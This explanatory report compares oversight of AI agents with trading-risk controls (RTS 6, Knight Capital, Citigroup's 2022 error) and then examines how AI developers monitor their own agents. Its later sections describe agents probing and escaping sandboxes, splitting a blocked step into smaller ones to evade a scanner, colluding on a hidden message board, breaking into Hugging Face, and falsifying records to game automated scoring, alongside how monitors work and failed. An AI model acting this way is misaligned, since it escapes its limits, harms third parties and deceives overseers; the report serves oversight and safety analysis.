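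Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger and less frequent decisions. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. The higher rate for plans suggests that users read them, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

Users also seem to move toward this kind of supervision as they gain experience. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, says that new users of Claude Code let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that the share exceeds 40% among people who have used it for 750 sessions, and that they interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They apparently stop approving each action and intervene when something looks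 wrong.

Anthropic notes that Claude Code requires approval for each action by default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions prevented any harm, because they count an interruption to change the color of a button the same as one that stops the agent from deleting a database.

Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many agents interact, so setting limits in advance may be the only option for them. These limits also don't weaken when people get tired later in the day. None of the studies here compares harm at firms that supervise this way with harm at firms that review each action, so the evidence for this approach is indirect.

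People who no longer do the ordinary work also gradually become worse at judging the difficult cases. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping a share of decisions for humans to make. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular practice without AI assistance, rotating people between tasks, and making sure that reviewers don't benefit from the approvals they give. A firm that has just automated a department to save money may find it hard to justify keeping some decisions for humans, since it means paying people to do work that the system could do.

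Checking a sample of decisions is little use when a single decision can do serious harm, so a person still needs to approve a few decisions before they take effect. Anthropic recommends that developers review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when its automated check is on. They will probably review these changes better if approval requests are rare. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did badly from the start, but they did worst after clicking through 50 unimportant requests.

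## What do the rules and failures of algorithmic trading show?

Securities regulators now require many of the checks described so far. A faulty trading program can lose more in a minute than the small shop could refund in a year. The United States adopted its main rule in 2010, and a more detailed European one took effect in January 2018. Knight Capital's failure in 2012 happened under the American rule, and a $444 billion typing error at Citigroup's London office in 2022 happened under the UK's version of the European one.

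### What the European rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, applies to investment firms whose software decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. The UK kept it after leaving the EU. The regulation requires several layers of control that work at different speeds.

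| Control | What the firm must do | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits (Article 15) | Block orders with unusual prices, values or sizes, and cap the number of messages sent | Before the order reaches the exchange |
| Real-time monitoring (Article 16) | Watch all algorithmic trading for signs of disorder | Alert within five seconds |
| Kill functionality (Article 12) | Be able to cancel any or all orders that haven't yet traded | Immediately |
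| Post-trade controls (Article 17) | Track the firm's exposure and compare its records with those of exchanges and brokers | Continuously |
| Market abuse surveillance (Article 13) | Search orders and trades for signs of manipulation | By the next trading day |

The pre-trade limits are mostly hard limits. A firm must count an order toward them as soon as it sends the order, before any trade happens, much like reserving money for a refund before the payment goes through. Firms also need a throttle that counts how often a strategy has repeated itself. After a set number of repeats, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm can submit a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, and only if its risk managers verify the exception and a designated person authorizes it.

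Two parties must monitor the trading as it happens: the trader in charge of the algorithm, who knows what it is supposed to do, and a risk function that doesn't report to the trader and can challenge them. The five-second deadline applies only to the alert. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", with no fixed time limit, and the regulation's preamble allows for what is reasonable in efficiency and cost.

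To cancel the right orders, a firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each one, which Article 12 also requires. But canceling only affects orders that are still waiting, and once a trade has gone through, the firm owns the shares.

Surveillance for market abuse is slower because manipulation is harder to recognize than an oversized order. For example, a trader may place large orders they intend to cancel, to mislead others about demand. Each order may look normal, so the software has to find a pattern, and staff then compare it with the firm's other trading. Alerts are due at the start of the next trading day, or at the end of that day if the process is partly manual. Firms must review the system at least once a year, including how well it avoids false alarms and missed cases. Regulators do enforce these duties. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) fined Citigroup's London business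 £12.6 million over this kind of surveillance. (The FCA is the UK's Financial Conduct Authority.)

### How the American rule differs

In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled its case against Knight, the rule requires controls that prevent orders from exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds, totaled for each customer and for the whole firm. The controls must also prevent orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply.

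The controls must be "reasonably designed", but the rule leaves most of the design to the broker and has no equivalent of the five-second deadline. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so brokers had to learn its requirements from the Knight case. Inspectors can check compliance more easily under the European approach because they have a list to follow. The American approach can cover failures nobody listed, but a firm may wrongly believe that it complies, as Knight did.

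### Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

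The new code Knight installed in July 2012 reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

When the market opened on August 1, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter, so the server kept sending child orders after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but the router never received this information.

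Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the SEC's (2013) press release. The figure in the settlement order is 4 million completed trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to fix the problem before it cost any money. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

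Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but it hadn't linked the account to any control that could stop orders. Its tool for monitoring positions raised no alerts and didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to remember them. The tool also fell behind when volume was high.

Even so, senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account held positions from several sources. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

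### What would five seconds have been worth?

Knight's router sent about 1,500 orders a second on average, and the firm lost about $170,000 a second. An alert after five seconds would have come when the loss was about $850,000. If staff had then needed five minutes to decide and disconnect the router, the loss would have reached about $52 million. To keep the loss below $10 million, Knight would have had to detect the fault and stop the router within about 59 seconds.

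These are averages, and the loss probably didn't grow evenly. Knight's own trading moved prices, and it had to get rid of the positions afterwards. The first few seconds may have cost less than the average.

The $2 million limit would have been faster than the alert. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which would be $140,000 on $2 million. If the limit had blocked further orders, Knight might have lost less than it would have by the time of a five-second alert, without anyone having to make a decision. One of Knight's trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

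A simple count might also have worked. The SEC suggested comparing the number of orders leaving a router with the number entering it. Knight completed about 19,000 trades for each customer order. The throttle in RTS 6 is similar in principle, but it would help only if the firm counted repeats at the right point. Knight kept its count in a different part of the system from the router.

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) lists four controls that might have contained the loss: a cap on orders per period, a kill switch, a position limit for the day, and a limit on losses. The bank's researchers interviewed people at trading firms, brokers, exchanges and technology vendors, and found that runaway algorithms were more common than they had expected. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms and every exchange in the study had experienced at least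 one. One firm had a second incident because someone introduced a bug while fixing the first.

Most of the firms that built their own trading systems applied fewer checks to some strategies, partly because each check delayed the order.

Knight had also concluded that it complied with the market access rule. In its review, it listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Ten months before the failure, another part of the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data in live trading. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders. It paid a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings.

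### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit of the index was worth about $7,700, so the software created a $444 billion basket of orders covering 349 stocks.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader didn't notice the error. The trader checked the total in one box on the screen, which the software normally calculated by multiplying the units by a price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the right total. Other boxes on the screen showed the true value.

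At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were for hard limits and the rest were for soft ones. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft warnings at once, and chose to override them without reading the full list. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation window that showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

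| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits before leaving the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader overrode the soft warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
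| Still able to trade when the trader canceled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the rest, and it lost $48 million. The trading algorithm was set to spread the sales over the day, and the damage would have been much greater if it had sent everything at once. Even so, European share prices outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

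The hard limits stopped more than half the value, but they applied to each stock separately and allowed orders of up to $2 billion for a single stock. There was no hard limit on the basket as a whole, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. New York's $4 billion limit would have blocked the entire basket.

London had a soft limit of $100 million on the basket's total value. The order triggered it, but the software lacked the market data to calculate the total, so the warning showed only that the figure was unavailable. The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see it. The missing data therefore weakened both the trader's own check and the most relevant warning. A safer design would block any order whose value it can't calculate.

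Some of the controls had also become looser over time. One suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it again before the error. The control suspended only eight of the orders. The PRA also found that traders elsewhere in the bank had changed a limit on trade value 985 times in just over a year without the required approval.

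### Fast alerts that nobody used

Citigroup's monitoring system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds, roughly as fast as RTS 6 requires. The team that normally watched these alerts was on leave and had handed over to colleagues whose main job was to monitor clients' orders. They didn't escalate the alerts. When the market fell, they phoned trading desks and checked news services to find out why.

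A separate team monitored trading independently, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering colleagues at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the basket. Nobody answered, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, when a risk screen showed that the desk held a negative position of $800 million, which was growing quickly. The trader had expected a positive position of just over $1 billion. Cancelling the order took several attempts, and it did not stop until 9:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after trading began. At the average rate of loss, about $58,000 a second, stopping the order after five seconds would have limited the loss to roughly $300,000.

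The trader's last three and a half minutes account for about a quarter of the delay. For most of the rest, alerts were on a screen but nobody connected them with the order. Combining the 284 alerts into one that named the trader and the total value might have made a difference, while a faster alert would have made almost none. An incident in 2018 had already shown the bank that its monitoring software didn't rank alerts by size. In that incident, staff missed half of a paired trade, which cost $2.7 million.

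Within 11 days, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard limit for the London desk's baskets, reduced the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, and lowered the price threshold back to 5%. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. The new basket limit is still 69 times the $58 million that the trader meant to sell. Hard limits have to leave room for the largest legitimate trade, so they can only catch mistakes larger than that. Another control would have to stop a mistaken basket worth $3 billion.

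### Circuit breakers on exchanges

Exchanges have their own limits, called circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading at preset price levels. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close normally halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The market reached the 7% level on four days in March 2020. Circuit breakers also apply to single stocks. In March 2012, a software fault at the exchange company BATS cut Apple's share price by 9%, and trading in the stock paused for five minutes.

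Circuit breakers stop trading without anyone having to judge whether a particular fall is justified. RTS 6 requires an alert at any firm whose algorithm triggers one.

But a circuit breaker can act only after the price has moved, and some breaches hardly move it. One exchange told the Chicago Fed that it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved the price a lot, but not one that slowly built up a position. Even Knight's trading didn't move every stock sharply. The SEC counted 37 of 154 stocks in which Knight made more than half the trades and the price moved more than 10%. The 4% fall during Citigroup's error was also well short of what would halt the American market.

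### What have regulators added since?

British and European regulators have recently published guidance on existing rules but have not created new ones. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server that no order could bypass. The weaknesses were mostly in staffing and oversight. At some firms, it was unclear who was responsible for a control, or compliance staff didn't understand it well enough to challenge the traders. Sometimes a few employees had to handle many market abuse alerts. The FCA required formal assurances, called attestations, from two of the firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The result is encouraging, but the review began with the firms' own assessments, and Knight's assessment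 had also looked satisfactory.

In February 2026 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, based partly on a review of pre-trade controls prompted by the 2022 crash in Nordic markets. The briefing isn't binding, but it guides national regulators on how to interpret RTS 6. Firms must have hard limits, and traders must not get around them by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

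ESMA strongly recommends soft limits as well, set at lower levels. Overriding one should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details, and repeated warnings should also alert the monitoring staff. Retyping the amount might have exposed Citigroup's mistake, although a trader could easily type it into the same wrong box twice. Telling the monitoring staff how many warnings the trader had just dismissed seems more promising.

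The briefing also discusses AI, which RTS 6 doesn't specifically mention. ESMA considers it good practice to think about retesting a system after retraining its machine-learning components. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change in behavior. A firm that keeps adjusting its refund agent's instructions could have the same problem.

Guidance can't do much to prevent fatigue and complacency. *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II* reports interviews from 2021 with 19 practitioners, including three regulators. Most of their firms had tried hard to follow RTS 6. The main threats to their controls were fatigue, complacency, pressure on costs, too much reliance on outside expertise, and limits set too generously. The participants came from the author's professional network, so they may not be typical, but several of these weaknesses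 also appeared at Citigroup in 2022.

### How well does the comparison fit AI decisions?

The comparison fits best where an AI system spends money or uses another resource that a firm can count. The shop's $10,000 daily limit resembles a trading firm's capital threshold, and it is just as useless if the payment tool can exceed it. A firm can also copy the throttle on repeated actions, the separate monitor with authority to challenge, and the requirement to know which system sent each order.

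A rule for systems outside trading shouldn't copy the five-second limit on alerts. At the loss rates used earlier, a five-second delay would cost the retailer about $2 and the payment platform $4,000, compared with $850,000 for Knight. The retailer could take hours to raise an alert and still lose less than Knight did in a tenth of a second, so it would do better to spend money on making alerts more accurate than on making them faster.

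Trading firms can calculate their exposure quickly because every order has a price, a size and a standard format. Many AI decisions have no comparable data. The record of a rejected insurance claim may show the amount claimed, but not the harm if the rejection was wrong. An agent that edits a contract or answers a medical question may produce no number. A firm could still limit how many such decisions the system makes, but 100 wrong rejections would count the same toward that limit as 100 correct ones.

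Trading has this problem too, because no order has a field that records whether the trader meant to deceive anyone. RTS 6 therefore allows market abuse alerts to come as late as the next trading day. Those next-day alerts are a better model for the shop's limit on wrong refunds than the five-second alert.

Mistakes in trading are also easier to undo, though doing so costs money. Knight could sell the shares it didn't want and buy back those it had sold, and it knew afterwards how much money it had lost. Someone who lost their home because their claim was wrongly rejected can't undo the loss this way.

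Trading firms also have an outside check, because exchanges see many firms' orders and can halt the market when one firm's own controls fail. Most AI agents have none. A bank might notice a sudden rise in the shop's refunds, but nobody can halt every insurer's claims software when rejections rise by 7%. Even in trading, the Chicago Fed found that a firm's positions could be spread across several brokers and exchanges, none of which knew the total.

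It is hard to say how well the trading rules work overall, because there is no good count of the disasters they have prevented. Regulators publish detailed accounts of failures, while an order that a limit blocks usually stays inside the firm. Knight failed about a year after the market access rule took effect, and Citigroup's error came more than four years after RTS 6 did. Both firms lacked a control that the regulator said they needed, which suggests that the controls are sensible but that a legal duty doesn't guarantee firms will have them.

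## How quickly do AI developers catch their own agents out of bounds?

Companies that develop AI models also use agents to write code and test newer models. They should be better placed than their customers to notice a breach, because they can read everything an agent does as well as its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of breaches by their own agents, with enough dates to work out how long detection took, which was about three months in the slowest case.

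### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. A language model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each full session, including what the agent saw, its tool calls and its chain of thought. The monitor covered 99.9% of this coding traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local setups. Severe cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

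The monitor found agents that disguised commands, called other copies of the model to get around restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, or tried to manipulate their users with planted instructions. OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming, and concluded that its models were too eager to finish the task. The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported independently. That is a fairly easy test to pass, because it leaves out any breach that both the employees and the monitor missed.

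If the newest model monitors copies of itself, the monitor and the model it watches may fail in the same way. OpenAI's researchers say they run several monitors on each session, including older models.

Thirty minutes is quick for a human review, but an agent that acts every ten seconds would take another 180 actions in that time.

### From single actions to whole sessions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for days or weeks. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction in their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. By July, this behavior had given OpenAI a reason to change what its monitors looked for.

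In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the instructions that came with the task, which were to submit results to a public GitHub page. It spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

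In another case, a scanner blocked one of the model's steps, and the model reached the same result through smaller steps that each looked acceptable. Checking each action separately can't catch this, just as the small shop's checks might allow both a change of bank details and a refund.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue. The final decision therefore rests with someone who wants the task finished, much as it did with Citigroup's trader when the 711 warnings appeared.

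To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It gave no counts, and the model did not always attempt the same thing on the second run. One miss was a command to kill every process on the machine that the model had permission to kill. The command timed out, so the low severity may partly reflect luck.

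OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026. The same day, it found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

The other company was Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox without direct internet access and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model trained to be persistent did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

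OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all used the same internal package server to download software. They discovered that they could leave messages on it and use it to reach the internet. OpenAI gives the following dates in its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Posted the first message on the package server | |
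| May 26 | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Gained administrator access to the server | |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Used the server so heavily that it failed | A second alert led staff to the administrator access, and they took the server offline |
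| July 7 | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 19 | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | | Staff connected the agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |

The agents got in using login credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They first extracted confidential information at 04:38 on July 11, more than three days after they regained internet access. At 16:07 they ran their first command on one of the machines that process datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from that machine to administrator-level access on several clusters (groups of connected servers).

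OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, after reading about the intrusion, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. The alert on July 19 concerned a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's systems. Without that attack, OpenAI might have first learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

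### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model separates real threats from noise in the company's security signals, and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company cut off the agents' access on July 13. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last action came at 14:14, about 58 hours after they first obtained confidential information. By then they had downloaded four private code repositories and many credentials.

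July 11 was a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

Its investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They then used a model they could run on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. A firm that expects to use AI in an emergency should therefore check beforehand that the model will do the work.

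Hugging Face reacted within about two and a half days, even though it knew nothing about the agents. But its task was easier in one respect, because a stranger running commands on a production server is obviously wrong. OpenAI's staff were watching a test in which the agents were assigned to hack, where an agent scanning a network may look as though it is following instructions.

### Missing coverage

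OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover the test. OpenAI said the monitoring had focused on its staff's use of coding agents, not on research work such as evaluations. The 99.9% figure from March was accurate for coding traffic, but it did not measure what share of all OpenAI's agents was monitored. A firm that reports its monitoring coverage should therefore first count all its agents, including those in tests.

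The alerts that did come were from general security and reliability tools, which responded to a network scan, a failed server and some unusual requests to an access-control system. All three were effects of the agents' actions, and they appeared only after the agents had been out of bounds for some time.

The agents' reasoning would have revealed much more. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent's reaction to finding the board was "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Around 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

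METR found that agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined anyway to help the other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Harm could therefore grow much faster than it would with one agent acting alone. More than 50 agents had found the board within a few hours of its first message, so a half-day delay in detection could leave developers with hundreds of agents to stop instead of one.

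A monitor that checked only for malice might still have missed all this. Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate the intrusion at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI believes the agents were looking for solutions to the test online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. On either account they were trying to get a good score, and a monitor would have been more useful if it checked whether they were staying inside their limits.

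### Misjudged alerts

The monitoring worked on June 27, raising an alert within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access. Responders correctly traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Unlike at Knight Capital, where nobody had read the e-mails about the fault, people investigated this alert, but they let the system run after the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

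This was probably the best chance to prevent the intrusion, which began two weeks later. OpenAI does not explain the advice, but one likely reason is that a scan is normal in a hacking test and the agents had not visibly harmed anyone.

Staff responded to the second alert faster and more thoroughly. They took the server offline the same day, withdrew the agents' shared credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and brought a rebuilt server online early on July 6. Cybersecurity tests resumed the next day. The agents were back on the internet by another route at 00:06 on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt server started.

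Staff had fixed the server but not the agents. Some of these agents came from a model that was trained while the first message board and the internet connection were available, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar behavior. Blocking one route was therefore unlikely to be enough. The equivalent for the refund agent would be to block one set of forged receipts and switch the agent back on without finding out why it accepts forgeries.

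Anthropic has also misjudged alerts. It uses automated monitors to check the tasks it trains its models on, since a flawed task can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training too long. The company is now making warnings harder to dismiss, which may help but also gives reviewers more work whenever the monitor is wrong.

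### Unclear authority

At least two groups at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages: one team in late May and the responders on June 27. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't realize in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. The people who knew apparently either couldn't stop the tests or didn't think stopping them was their job.

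OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system and approve a restart after an incident of this kind, and which behavior staff must escalate. This suggests that these rules weren't clear before. The behavior also didn't fit the usual categories, because security teams look for intruders, alignment teams study how models behave, and here the company's own models were behaving like intruders.

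On July 19, staff took the alert seriously but did not begin to stop the tests until five hours and 34 minutes after it. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and took control of one of the servers the sandbox ran on. An agent completed its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before staff began to shut the test down.

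Stopping all the related work took even longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on July 20 and reported three days later that it had shut down all work involving the same family of research models. It then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt every test of a given type, which should reduce the searching.

Better coverage alone might not have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI's staff had two alerts beforehand and misread the first. But coverage also affects how responders interpret alerts, because a network scan is much harder to explain innocently when they can also read the agent's plan to get around its restrictions.

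### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
2. When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. More powerful investigators take the harder cases.
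3. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system brings up a concern. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The stages are necessary because the first one makes so many judgments. Suppose the agents produce a billion tokens a day and the detectors wrongly flag one token in a million. They would then raise 1,000 false flags a day, far too many for people to investigate but manageable for software.

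Under the fourth step, staff who are unsure about an alert can no longer let the test continue. They must first show that the alert is false. On June 27 the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. They couldn't have shown that the alert was false, because the agents really were using the server to get around the network's limits. But the rule applies only to the most serious alerts, so the test could still have continued if the system or a member of staff had classed the scan as minor.

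On July 19, with an alert at 12:03, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

The two half-hours don't include any delay between the breach and the monitoring system raising a concern, or the time staff need afterward to stop the system. Even so, a total of one or two hours would have been short enough to matter at Hugging Face, where the agents took most of a day to spread. It would also be fast enough for the larger retailer, but not for the payment platform, which would lose nearly $2.9 million in the first hour.

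Coverage is also wider. The system is mandatory whenever OpenAI gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or evaluation. For Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, it has been mandatory for all use with tools since August 7.

### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents adds about 20% to the computing they use, though the figure varies a lot between types of work. A company spokesperson told The Next Web that this is an internal research cost (*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*), so it does not directly raise the price of OpenAI's products.

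A 20% overhead is well below that of running the agent a second time, which Partnership on AI had given as a realistic estimate for monitoring. The difference probably arises because only some sessions go on from the detectors to a full investigation. If, for illustration, the detectors added 2% and a full investigation used as much computing as the session itself, a 20% overhead would cover investigating 18% of sessions. OpenAI has not said how the overhead actually divides. A company with less money could investigate fewer sessions, but it would rely more on the detectors being right.

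Monitoring a refund agent looks inexpensive. If each of the small shop's 300 daily requests cost ten cents in computing, monitoring at the same rate would add $6 a day. But the shop doesn't have OpenAI's detectors, which need access to a model's internal activity. A customer who rents a model over the internet usually sees only its output.

A developer could also focus more of its monitoring on the tasks most likely to cause trouble. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. OpenAI found that these tasks, 22% of the total, accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had more time to reason were also more likely to join the discussion. A monitor that gave priority to long runs on unsolved tasks would therefore have covered the runs where this behavior was most likely. Removing the impossible tasks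 would be better still, and Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check that each challenge has a solution.

### Would the new system have caught the intrusion?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The dates make this believable. To give a full day's warning, the page would have had to go out by about 04:38 on July 10. By then the agents had been on the internet for more than two days, had built their message board and had broken out of the inner layer of their sandbox. They often described what they were doing explicitly in their reasoning, so there was plenty of evidence for the monitor to detect.

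The claim may be too modest. A system that inspects every token and aims to send an alert within 30 minutes should arguably have paged staff on July 8, three days before the intrusion. "More than a day" could mean three days, or it could mean that the monitor missed the first signs and caught later ones. OpenAI doesn't say when the page would have gone out, so it's unclear which is true.

A better reason for doubt is that OpenAI already knew what had happened when it tested the system. It used what it had learned from the incident to review past runs, and it acknowledges that hindsight had improved its ability to find this sort of behavior. A monitor adjusted this way ought to catch the case it was adjusted for, but the next incident may look different.

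The statement also omits the monitor's false-alarm rate. According to METR, the ExploitGym experiments that began in July launched tens of thousands of agents, nearly all of which were supposed to be hacking something. If the monitor paged staff about 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, it would produce 200 false alarms, and staff who had dismissed those might well dismiss a real one.

The agents may have damaged some of the evidence that a monitor would read. They were trying to fool the automatic scoring, and wrote nothing to suggest that they wanted to deceive people. METR found false entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, all of them small tests, and warns that it may have missed others. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors read a different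 record from the one METR received. Encouragingly, the agents seemed uninterested in altering their chain of thought, where their intentions were easiest to read.

No outside estimate of coverage fills the gap, because METR's investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the figures published so far are the company's own.

A stronger test would freeze the monitor, run it on incidents its designers had never studied, and count false alarms on ordinary work as well as misses. Anthropic did part of this when it let Apollo Research attack Claude Code's auto mode with methods Anthropic hadn't seen. OpenAI hasn't published anything similar, but for now it seems likely that the new system would have paged somebody in time. It is less certain that this person would have stopped the test, because on June 27 somebody saw much of the same behavior and decided not to.

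### Breaches that Anthropic found afterwards

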